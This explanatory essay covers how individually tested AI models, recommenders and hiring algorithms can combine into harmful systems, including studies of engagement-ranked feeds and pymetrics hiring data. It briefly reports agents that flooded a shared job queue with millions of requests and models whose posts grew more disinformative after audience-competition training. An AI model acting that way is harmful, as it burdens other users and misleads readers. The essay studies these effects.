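# When individually well-behaved AI models combine into harmful information ecosystems

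## What "well-behaved" means for one model and why it may not carry over

AI developers mostly test their models one at a time. They measure how often a model gets facts right, whether it treats similar people alike, and whether it refuses to help with a crime. A model can pass all of these tests and still contribute to harm when thousands of people rely on it, other models work beside it, or its own output is fed back to it as data. For example, if every employer in a trade uses the same hiring filter (an example of what researchers call algorithmic monoculture), an applicant it wrongly rejects has nowhere else in that trade to apply, however low the filter's error rate.

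A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is software trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. An AI agent is a language model that takes actions with tools over many steps, with "relatively little human intervention during execution" (*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, 2026). A recommender system chooses or orders what each user sees, such as the posts in a social media feed. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, or in line with human values. Developers usually align language models by training them on people's ratings of their answers or on feedback derived from written principles. All this software operates within an information ecosystem, which consists of the people, institutions, models and platforms that produce, select and consume information, and the links among them.

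### Properties that compose and properties that do not

A per-model safety property is one that a tester can check on a model in isolation. The usual ones are accuracy, fairness, honesty and refusal of harmful requests. "Safety" is a loose term for these properties. Fearnley and Habli argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that AI researchers have stretched the term well beyond its meaning in safety science to cover both milder harms and different kinds of harm. The practical remedy is to name the specific property each time.

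A property composes if a system has it whenever all its parts have it. Some properties compose. If no model in a collection ever outputs a link to a certain website, a feed assembled from their outputs will not contain one. Average accuracy also composes. If each of ten models errs on at most 5% of questions, their average error rate is at most 5%.

Fairness carries over less well, as *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves. The paper uses a definition called individual fairness, which requires that the more alike two people are for the purpose of a task, the closer their chances of a favourable outcome must be. Suppose a job advertiser and a grocery advertiser compete for one slot on a web page, and the grocery advertiser wins whenever both bid. Two people are equally qualified for the job, and the job advertiser bids on each with probability 0.8, which is fair. The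 grocery advertiser bids on the first person with probability 0.5 and on the second with probability 0.1, which is also fair because the first person buys far more groceries. The first person then sees the job advert with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the second with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The two equally qualified people have very unequal chances of seeing the job advert, even though each advertiser is fair by its own standard.

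The numbers are only illustrative, but Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks with non-trivial standards of similarity, there are classifiers, each fair in isolation, whose combination is unfair under every tie-breaking rule. They don't prove that all combinations are unfair, but they think the problem is common in practice. They cite observational work in which job adverts meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because other advertisers competed harder for some groups' attention.

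Dwork and Ilvento's fix leaves both advertisers' classifiers unchanged. The platform first picks one of the two tasks at random, then runs only that advertiser's classifier. If each task is equally likely to be picked, both people see the job advert with probability 0.40, but the slot stays empty more often. Dwork and Ilvento also show that a designer can combine seemingly unfair parts into a fair whole. Testing the parts alone therefore can't establish whether the whole is fair or unfair. Such a test may even measure the wrong outcome. A school-leaver who applies to several comparable colleges needs at least one to say yes, and whether that happens can't be determined from any one college's admission rule alone.

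### What a test of one model leaves out

A test of one model runs it on a fixed set of inputs and scores the outputs. The result is typically a rate, such as the share *p* of inputs on which the model errs. The combined outcome of many models depends on *p*, but also on the joint distribution of errors across models, how today's outputs change later inputs, and harm to third parties whom the scoring leaves out.

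Shared errors are the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose ten advisers each err on 5% of questions. If their errors are independent, all ten are wrong together with probability 0.05 to the tenth power, about one in ten trillion. If the advisers are copies of one another, all ten are wrong together on 5% of questions, which is the maximum because they can't all be wrong more often than any one of them is. Rates in between are also possible. For example, if all ten get the same 1% of questions wrong and each errs independently on about 4% of the rest, they are all wrong together on 1% of questions. A tester who examines only one adviser would measure a 5% error rate in all three cases.

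Whether the copies are worse than advisers with independent errors depends on which kind of failure matters. In both cases, an average of half an adviser is wrong per question. But at least one of the ten is wrong on about 40% of questions if their errors are independent, and on only 5% if they are copies. Someone who needs all ten to be right is therefore better off with the copies. A person who asks for a second opinion, or an institution that decides by majority, relies on the advisers making different errors, so the copies offer them no protection.

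In experiments described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". The naming clash is trivial, but agents could repeat a bad decision in the same way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and often come from different companies.

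Feedback is harder to see in a test because the test holds the inputs fixed. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) takes its example from work on predictive policing by Danielle Ensign and colleagues. In a simplified version, two districts have the same crime rate, and a single patrol goes each day to the district with more recorded crime. The first district starts with 11 recorded incidents and the second with 10, so the patrol goes to the first. It finds an incident there, which makes the count 12 to 10, so it returns the next day. It never visits the second district, even though every record is accurate. Ensign and colleagues showed that such a feedback loop can run away even when the police observe crime accurately wherever they are.

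The same thing can happen inside one decision, when each agent reads what the previous one wrote. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, gave four agents the roles of regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate, and had them judge synthetic credit applications in turn, with the last agent's decision binding. They kept the agents and prompts unchanged and ran all 24 possible orders. With a small model, the approval rate went from 67% to above 95% depending on the order alone. (Elsewhere in the paper they put the spread for small models at 59 percentage points, so its exact size is uncertain.)

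In Bajaj and colleagues' experiments, the arrangement of the agents and the choice of model both mattered a great deal. The results therefore don't fully support the paper's thesis that safety depends on how the agents are connected and not on how large or well aligned each model is. When the agents voted separately and a judge combined the votes, the small model approved about 98% of applicants, whether they were good or bad risks, while a much larger model still approved 75% of the weakest applicants and 90% of the strongest.

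Finally, an externality is a harm or benefit to people outside the interaction that causes it. Anthropic also had agents submit jobs to a shared computer system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Requesting a place that often is harmless when a single agent is using an idle machine. On a shared system, nearly all the harm falls on everyone else in the queue, so a test that scores each agent on its own job will not detect it.

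Public offices may face a similar problem when chatbots make it easy to file a well-written application or complaint. The position paper *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (2026) warns that such filings could overwhelm agencies. The evidence so far is milder. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) found broad signs of flooding but no severe operational risk to governments.

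### An older idea from safety engineering

Engineers met this problem long before language models. Nancy Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), retells an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water into the reactor. Its programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all controls as they were. When it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it did as specified. But catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the cooling water had only begun to increase, so the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

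No component failed, and Leveson argues that more reliable components would not have helped. She separates reliability, the probability that a part meets its specification, from safety, which emerges from how the parts interact. An inspector can establish that a valve is reliable by examining it alone, but has to know what plant it is in to call it safe.

In AI, the best-known statement of this view is AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay mainly about misuse. In its example, the text of a phishing email is ordinary, and the malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model never sees. The essay allows exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) extends the view from misuse to interaction between models. It calls current safeguards "pointwise"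 because they govern how one instance responds to one input. It defines emergent systemic risk as a collective property that arises from interaction, reduces safety, reliability or accountability, and does not show up in single-model evaluations. Single-model tests therefore miss such risks by definition. How many real harms fit the definition is an empirical question that this conceptual paper does not try to settle.

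### Why the target has to come first

All of this presupposes that "well-behaved" is defined independently of outcomes. Otherwise, whenever a collection of models produced a bad result, a critic could say that a truly aligned model would have avoided contributing to it, so each model was misaligned after all. By that definition, well-behaved models could never combine into a harmful whole.

Großmann separates two senses of "misalignment". In the narrower sense, a system is misaligned if it departs from a specified target, such as what the developer or user intended, whether or not anyone is harmed. In a broader sense, which some philosophers use, a system is also misaligned if it produces harmful social outcomes. The broader sense is a problem because intentions are easy to reconstruct afterwards. Almost any harmful consequence was "unintended" by somebody, so misalignment becomes an explanation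 for every failure and no observation could count against it.

A purely backward-looking standard also has no natural time limit. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. People at the time would have considered this excellent behaviour. If Transformers then did severe damage decades later, the standard would retroactively make the inventor misaligned. Großmann draws a comparison with negligence law, which judges an act by what was knowable when the person acted. He proposes judging alignment in the same way, against a target fixed in advance.

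Under this definition, a company could choose an easy target, meet it, and call its model well-behaved, though the label would then be worth very little. "Well-behaved" here means only that a model met a stated standard, which may or may not have been a good one. The standard can also change over time. Once people know that a certain kind of loop or pile-up occurs, the next designer can foresee it and may include it in a target fixed in advance.

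Großmann argues that human values are too contested and changeable to serve as a target for alignment, which would seem to rule out a standard even for a single model. But he grants that narrow targets, such as a list of approved actions, can be specified, and most of the properties developers test are narrow. He concludes more broadly that individually aligned agents do not necessarily form an aligned group. He doubts that a separate standard for groups would solve this, because the same problem would recur when the group interacts with the rest of society.

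### Questions to ask of a case

Any claim that good models together produced a bad outcome raises three questions: what each model was checked for and whether it passed, what went wrong in the aggregate, and whether a better single model would have prevented it.

The first question is easy to overlook. A model can pass a test that misses a flaw, and that flaw can then look like an effect of interaction. Großmann cites experiments on collective misalignment, in which a group of agents settles on behaviour contrary to what its members choose alone, but he concedes that none of them shows the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The second question needs a baseline for comparison. For shared errors, the natural one is the rate at which the systems would fail together if each erred independently at its own observed rate.

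The answer to the third question varies by case. If ten identical advisers cut their error rate from 5% to 1%, they will all be wrong together on only 1% of questions. A better model therefore helps, but ten independent advisers would all be wrong on only one question in ten trillion, even with the 5% error rate. More accurate crime records would not break the patrol's feedback loop, but a designer could break it from inside that one system by discounting incidents found only because the patrol was there. In the job queue, an agent that asks only once a minute loses its place to the others, so the remedy has to be a limit that binds all of them.

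*Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) recommends controlled variation to find out which situation one is in. Researchers change the order in which agents act, what they can see of one another, or how much they remember, and check whether the harmful pattern persists. If it disappears while the models stay the same, the feature that changed is probably part of the cause. Researchers can do this in a simulation, but on a platform with millions of users they usually have to rely on changes that the company makes or that happen by accident.

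## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

Recommender systems on social media usually rank posts by engagement, which covers almost anything a user does with a post, such as liking it, replying, sharing it or just stopping to look. Before platforms ranked posts this way, users saw posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Some platforms still offer this chronological feed, so researchers can compare it with the ranked one.

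### From candidate posts to a score

X, called Twitter until July 2023, has published much of its ranking code. X says the software first gathers candidate posts from the accounts a user follows and from the rest of the platform, which a retrieval model searches for likely matches. In 2023, Twitter described the task as reducing roughly 500 million posts a day to a handful.

Next, a neural network predicts the probability that the user will like each candidate post, reply to it, share it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. The posts with the highest totals go to the top of the feed.

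The weights reflect what the company wants from its users, and they change often. When X published its working weights in August 2026, copying a link to a post counted 40 times as much as a like (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*). By late 2026 the ratio was about 28, according to figures that Mick, a user who reads each release, took from the public code (*X AI Algorithm Update*). Those figures were 0.708 points for a like, 20 for copying the link and minus 55.72 for "not interested".

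Suppose the network predicts that a user has a 10% chance of liking post A, a 0.5% chance of copying its link and a 0.1% chance of marking it "not interested". From these three actions alone, post A scores 0.10 × 0.708 + 0.005 × 20 − 0.001 × 55.72 = 0.115. Post B has half the chance of a like, twice the chance of a copied link and the same chance of being marked "not interested", so it scores 0.180 and ranks higher.

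The user then likes, replies or scrolls past, and the platform records the response. Engineers later retrain the network on these records. Since people can only react to posts they saw, the old rankings shape the data used to train the network for new ones.

### How two equally good posts drift apart

Suppose two posts, A and B, are equally good, in that 10% of the people who see either one will like it. The platform first shows each post to 100 people. By luck, A gets 11 likes and B gets 9. From then on, the post with more likes takes the top slot, which 800 people see every hour, and the other takes a lower slot, which 200 people see every hour. After ten hours, A has on average 811 likes and B has 209.

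Ranking posts by likes divided by views is better than counting likes, but it barely helps here. A's rate is now 811 out of 8,100, or 10.01%, and B's is 209 out of 2,100, or 9.95%. Both estimates are almost exactly right, yet A still has the top slot and four times the audience, because even a tiny difference in score determines which post ranks first. (In reality, chance would sometimes put B ahead.) This ranker would score almost perfectly on a test of prediction accuracy. A designer could stop the drift by having posts with almost equal scores take turns at the top.

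### Simulations of the retraining loop

With thousands of items and repeated retraining, the outcome is too complicated to work out by hand, so researchers simulate it. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulated two years of further shopping from the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers. For each purchase, a simulated customer either picked from the recommender's top 20 items or chose independently, mostly among popular items and past purchases. The adoption rate is the probability that a customer picks from the recommender's list. Every month, the researchers retrained the recommender on the new purchases.

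They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over items and close to 1 when nearly all go to a single item. Moving from zero to full adoption lowered the average individual Gini by 11% to 35%, depending on the algorithm, meaning that customers spread their own purchases more evenly. But most algorithms concentrated demand across all customers together, raising the collective Gini by up to 28%.

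Each person's choices can become more varied while the group's become less varied, which researchers call the diversity paradox. For example, if ten people who each bought a different niche product now all divide their purchases among the same five bestsellers, each person buys five products instead of one, but the group as a whole buys five instead of ten.

The effect depended heavily on the algorithm. At full adoption, LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular items, and the average similarity between two customers' purchases rose by 110%. Under NeuMF, similarity fell by as much as 33%, and overall concentration was about the same as without a recommender. NeuMF was also the most accurate of the seven algorithms, so variety did not require giving up accuracy in this simulation.

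*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) later corrected half of this result, the finding that recommendations broaden individual choices. The study used eight algorithms and added a dataset of music listening from Last.fm. When the adoption rate was held fixed, the diversity of simulated users' individual choices fell steadily from month to month, at every adoption rate and in both datasets. Recommendations still seemed to broaden individual choices when the final results were compared across adoption rates, but higher adoption only meant that the decline began from a more varied starting point.

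The recommender can't be the only cause of that decline, because the decline also occurred at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody follows the recommender. Some of the narrowing must come from how the simulation models people's own habits, because 40% of the items that simulated users consider on their own are ones they have often chosen before.

Concentration across the population depended on the market as well as the algorithm. In the Amazon data, the SpectralCF algorithm raised the collective Gini from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption and more than doubled the similarity between customers. In the Last.fm data, which has more than six times as many items, similarity rose by about 15% at most. A simple method that recommends items similar to a user's past choices increased variety there, for individual listeners and for the group as a whole.

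Some newer recommenders work more like language models. They represent each item as a short sequence of codes and generate that sequence one code at a time. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these generative recommenders with two conventional ones over 15 rounds of recommendation and retraining. Language models simulated about 4,900 shoppers for office products and 19,400 for toys. In each round, a shopper saw five items and picked one.

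The range of product categories that shoppers saw usually narrowed under both kinds of recommender, but generally more slowly under the generative ones. For office products, the final overlap between two shoppers' lists, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.22 and 0.14 for the two conventional systems and 0.11 and 0.06 for the two generative ones. For toys, one generative system had the lowest overlap of the four, at 0.01, and the other had the highest, at 0.06. Larger generative models kept using a wider range of codes, which suggests that size helps.

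None of these simulations covers a social media feed, in which the users also write the posts. The simulated people are also simpler than real ones. The shoppers in Yang and colleagues' study had to choose one of the five items every time and couldn't search elsewhere or leave. The simulations show that a retraining loop can concentrate demand and that the choice of algorithm matters, but they don't show how large the effect is on a real platform.

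### What people engage with and what they want

Engagement is easy to measure, but it may be a poor guide to what people want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten posts in each user's ranked feed and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated these posts in random order.

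The ranked posts expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. (By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.) They also left readers feeling somewhat worse about those opponents. Users said they wanted to see the ranked posts slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but wanted to see the ranked political posts less than the chronological ones, by 0.18. Yet in Twitter's internal tests, people had spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a newer study that similarly concluded that X's ranking treats outrage as a sign of interest.

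One possible remedy is to rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues tested this by re-ranking about 20 posts for each user according to that user's own ratings. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because posts from the other political side had dropped out. Hostility toward the reader's own side became rarer, while hostility toward the other side stayed about as common as in the engagement-ranked feed. A platform with more posts to choose from might do better, since engagement ranking had picked about half of this small pool. Still, ranking by stated preferences could make feeds more one-sided.

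### Experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X

The first large experiments suggested that ranked feeds don't change people's politics. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and other academics worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. These users engaged less with the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarization.

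Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of turning ranking on and of turning it off. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Roughly three-quarters had previously used the ranked feed, and the rest the chronological one.

Turning on the ranked feed increased engagement and moved opinions in a conservative direction. Of the people who switched to it, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations.

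Turning ranking off moved the same index by 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This comparison included 3,759 people, about three times as many as the 1,206 in the other one, so a small sample doesn't explain the null result. Neither switch had a detectable effect on party identification or affective polarization, which is dislike of the opposing party and its supporters.

The accounts that people follow may explain why the effect ran in only one direction. Compared with the chronological feed, X's ranked feed contained 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organizations. It also contained 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal posts. Some people who switched to the ranked feed started following conservative activists whose posts they saw there. The chronological feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, so the activists' posts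 keep appearing after the user turns ranking off. In a subsample with available feed data, people the experiment had moved to the ranked feed had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had never switched.

This mechanism could also explain the earlier null results. Most Facebook and Instagram users in 2020 had probably used ranked feeds for years and chosen many of the accounts they followed under the influence of ranking. A few months without ranking would not undo those choices. The Meta experiments would then have measured the effect of removing ranking after years of use, which may be much smaller than ranking's total effect.

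The explanation is plausible but not proven. People who had chosen X's chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and may react more strongly to ranking. X's algorithm and mix of users also differ from Meta's. Gauthier and colleagues want experiments that turn ranking on at other platforms. They also found signs that opinions shifted mainly among Republicans and independents, so the effect might be different on a platform that promotes both sides equally.

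Ranking could still affect affective polarization despite their null result. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) targeted one kind of post instead of switching the whole feed. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could re-order their X feeds. After three days without changes, the extension altered the treatment groups' feeds for a week. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as animosity toward the other party or support for undemocratic practices. These posts made up about a tenth of the average feed.

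One experiment moved the flagged posts far down the feed, and the other added more of them. On a thermometer scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the opposing party than the control group, and people who saw more of them felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate this with about three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States. The 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be considerably smaller or larger. The changes had no significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X, so a platform could perhaps make them without losing much engagement.

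### What experiments on individual users miss

These experiments changed the feeds of relatively few people and left the rest of the platform unchanged. Participants in every group therefore read posts by people who were used to writing for a ranked feed. If ranking changes what people write, it changes the chronological feed too, and a comparison between the two feeds will miss that part of the effect.

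Suppose, with invented numbers, that hostile posts would make up 10% of everyone's feed if the platform had never ranked by engagement. Once it does, authors learn that hostile posts get more engagement, and the hostile share of all new posts rises to 15%. Ranking also moves these posts higher, so they make up 20% of a ranked feed. An experiment that compares ranked feeds with chronological ones, which now contain 15% hostile posts, will find a difference of 5 percentage points, although the full effect is 10. An experiment could also overstate the effect, for example if ranking led most authors to write harmless entertainment. Randomizing whole communities instead of individual users would capture more of ranking's effect on what authors write.

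There is some evidence that authors write posts to rank well. According to Mick, X now labels posts that push people to reply, share or click. X says the ranker ignores predicted replies to a post with the relevant label. One switch is missing from the public code, so this rule may not be active yet.

Language models could adapt to an audience faster than human authors do. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write social media posts about news articles. Another language model played twenty readers, who chose between pairs of posts. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning posts and, in one version, also on the readers' comments. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

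After training with comments, Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained model 57.5% of the time, but the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The paper's headline figure of 188.6% more disinformation comes from this one result. Llama also won more often after the same training, but the share of its posts containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became somewhat more common with both models. Competition for an audience can therefore make a model less truthful, but it doesn't always. Real people took part only in a separate test of sales pitches, so their response to the posts is unknown.

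Per-model testing can catch this failure if someone repeats the tests after training, since they would reveal the trained Qwen model's extra disinformation. Such testing is less useful for explaining why authors would keep using the model. An author who trains a model this way gains an advantage over rivals who don't. If they all do it, the advantages largely cancel out, but readers still see the falsehoods.

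### A bad objective or a bad interaction?

Twitter's engineers tested whether the ranked feed increased the time people spent on the platform, and it did. By the company's standard, the ranker was well-behaved. This fits Großmann's proposal to judge a system against a target fixed in advance. The harm would then come from the interaction between the ranker, its users and the people who write for it.

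But the company may simply have chosen a bad target. A survey about each user's own feed was enough for Milli and colleagues to find that the ranker selected political posts that people would rather not see. For angry political content, this second interpretation seems better, because the flaw is visible in a single model's output and a better objective for that model would remove at least some of the harm.

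Surveys of individual satisfaction can miss concentration, however. In the example of the two posts, they would have revealed no problem, because users liked both posts equally and the ranker's predictions were nearly perfect. The same applies to feeds that leave out the other political side because users prefer it that way. Each user may be content while the public as a whole hears fewer opposing views.

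A better ranker could still prevent much of this, because one company can change the ranking for everyone on its platform at once. But it would need an objective that covers the whole population, such as how evenly attention is spread among authors or whether a post wins approval from groups that usually disagree.

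## Hiring algorithms from a single vendor

Employers decide separately whom to hire, but algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, can link their decisions. More than 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, and many buy them from the same few vendors, as Bommasani, Bana and colleagues note in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026). In 2023, over 60% of the hundred largest US companies used algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue.

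### How a more accurate ranking can lead to worse hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can lower the quality of hiring even in ordinary conditions, without the sudden, shared breakdown that people usually worry about. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. A candidate is worth the same to both firms, but neither can observe that worth directly. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The human evaluators are equally accurate and make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

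Suppose there are three candidates and the firms care only about hiring the best one. In the Mallows model, a standard formula for imperfect rankings, the probability of a ranking is proportional to φ^(−d), where d is the number of pairs of candidates in the wrong order and φ measures accuracy. If φ is 2, each wrongly ordered pair halves the probability. The correct ranking has weight 1, the two rankings with one wrong pair have weight 1/2 each, the two with two wrong pairs have 1/4 each, and the complete reversal has 1/8, for a total of 2.625. The best candidate comes first in the correct ranking and in one of the two with a single wrong pair. A human evaluator with φ = 2 therefore ranks the best candidate first with probability 1.5/2.625, or 57%. An algorithm with φ = 2.2 does so 60% of the time.

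A firm's chance of hiring the best candidate depends on what both firms use:

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 44.2% | 43.1% |
| Firm uses the shared algorithm | 46.3% | 43.8% |

A firm is better off using the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each then has a 43.8% chance of hiring the best candidate, compared with 44.2% if both had kept their own evaluators. The chance that either firm hires the best candidate falls from 88.4% to 87.6%.

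The loss comes from the firm that hires second. With human evaluators, the first firm misses the best candidate 43% of the time, but the second firm then finds her 73% of the time because it has a fresh ranking. With the shared algorithm, the first firm misses her only 40% of the time, but the second firm then finds her only 69% of the time because it has to reuse the ranking that missed her.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under the Mallows model, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though it leaves them jointly worse off. The algorithm's advantage has to be fairly small, though. With φ = 3 in the example above, the two firms would hire the best candidate 92% of the time, so sharing the algorithm would be an improvement. The result also depends on the kind of error. Under Plackett-Luce, another standard model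 of rankings, sharing does no harm.

The losses in their numerical examples are small. In one, the total value of the people hired falls by about 4%, and in another, with three firms, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show that when each firm picks its ranking in its own interest, the total value of the hires is at least half of what the best choice of rankings would achieve. They allow any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings, but assume that no hire has negative value and that every ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one.

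The proof starts with the person each firm would have hired under that best choice. If a rival has hired this person, their value already counts toward the total. If not, the firm could have switched rankings and expected to do at least as well, so its actual choice can't be much worse. The limit no longer holds if the rankings are systematically biased, which is a common complaint about hiring algorithms.

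### Four million applications to one vendor's clients

Applicants have a worry separate from the quality of the people hired, which is that the same people get the same result from many decision-makers. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) named this outcome homogenization in *Picking on the Same Person*. They suggested that it would grow as decision-makers shared more data and models, but they had no hiring records to test this on.

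The 2026 study obtained such records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications, which 3.4 million people sent to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants play 12 or 16 short games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those above 0.5. On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. (An employer could still interview a rejected applicant, but with about 2,400 applications per position, few would have had time to.)

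Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that were each used by more than one company, so a rejection by one company guaranteed a rejection by any other using the same model. Few applicants applied to two such companies. Far more often, different models assessed an applicant using the same record of their gameplay. Twelve of the games are the same for every position, and pymetrics lets people play only once every 330 days. For most of a year, one bad session may therefore count against someone in every application that uses the games.

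### How much joint rejection to expect by chance

Some people will be rejected everywhere through bad luck alone, so the researchers compared joint rejections with the rate expected from independent decisions, which they call the baseline of independence. Under this baseline, if an applicant applies to *k* positions with rejection rates r₁ to r_k, the chance that all of them reject her is r₁ × r₂ × … × r_k. The number of recommendations she receives follows a Poisson-binomial distribution, like the number of heads from tossing coins that each have their own bias. The same baseline can be used for any systems that judge the same cases, including commercial prediction services and language models in simulated hiring.

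If rejections were independent, at the average rate of 41.8%, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them (0.418⁴). In the data, 10% of these applicants got no recommendation. For people who applied to ten positions, the expected figure is about 0.02%, and the observed figure was 4%. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so 4% is about 21 people, compared with an expected number of less than one.

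These simple figures exaggerate the gap, because some positions reject far more people than others. If half of all applicants apply only to positions that reject 60% and the other half only to positions that reject about 24%, the average is still 41.8%, but 6.6% of people would get four rejections if the decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the baseline from the rejection rates of the positions each person applied to. The observed rate of joint rejection was still significantly above this baseline for every number of applications.

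They also applied the method to an experiment in which Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. Over the whole dataset, the results differed from the baseline for independent decisions by no more than chance would produce. Among applicants with two applications, 58.2% got no callback, against a baseline of 57.7%. With four applications, the figures were 28.9% and 33.3%. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the excess in the pymetrics data may be specific to having one provider evaluate everyone.

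The experiment is a weak control, however. Kline and his colleagues designed the résumés to be equally appealing to employers, so separate employers had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ in how well they suit the jobs they apply for, and this alone can raise joint rejection well above the baseline. Suppose half of all applicants are well suited and face a 20% chance of rejection each time, while the other half are poorly suited and face a 64% chance. Four employers with separate evaluators would then all reject about 8% of applicants, which is most of the way from 3% to the observed 10%. For ten applications the figure would be under 1%, far short of 4%, but a wider spread of suitability could account for that too.

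The two datasets also differ in other ways. The experiment covered only entry-level jobs in the United States, measured callbacks instead of test passes, and probably included some employers that also used algorithms. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, says in Smith's *Q&A* (2026), "There is no causal evidence in our paper." The data show that joint rejection was common among pymetrics applicants, but not how much less common it would have been with several vendors.

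### What happens if people apply more widely

Because the models always give the same score to the same games record, the researchers could find out what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants and obtained results for 939 applicants. Each of them got recommendations from at least 52 models, or 11%.

Nobody applies to 495 kinds of job, so Bommasani and colleagues also tested a more realistic range. They let each person apply to any model that shared at least one applicant with the models that had actually assessed that person. This raised the average number of models available to each person from 1.23 to 145. When they drew models at random from each person's range, it took 25 applications to bring the rate of joint rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

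The figure of 25 is an average over all applicants, and the burden varies widely among them. For the applicant whom only 52 models recommended, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of ten models drawn at random from the full set would recommend them, and about a 6% chance that none of 25 would. Even a recommended applicant still has to get past a human recruiter.

### Racial disparities that the average concealed

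The study's other main finding is about race. US regulators use a "four-fifths rule", which flags a position if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most-selected group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. The ratio of the two rates is called the impact ratio. Across all positions combined, pymetrics models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90, so pymetrics passes. The company had published similar results and tried to remove bias from each model during training.

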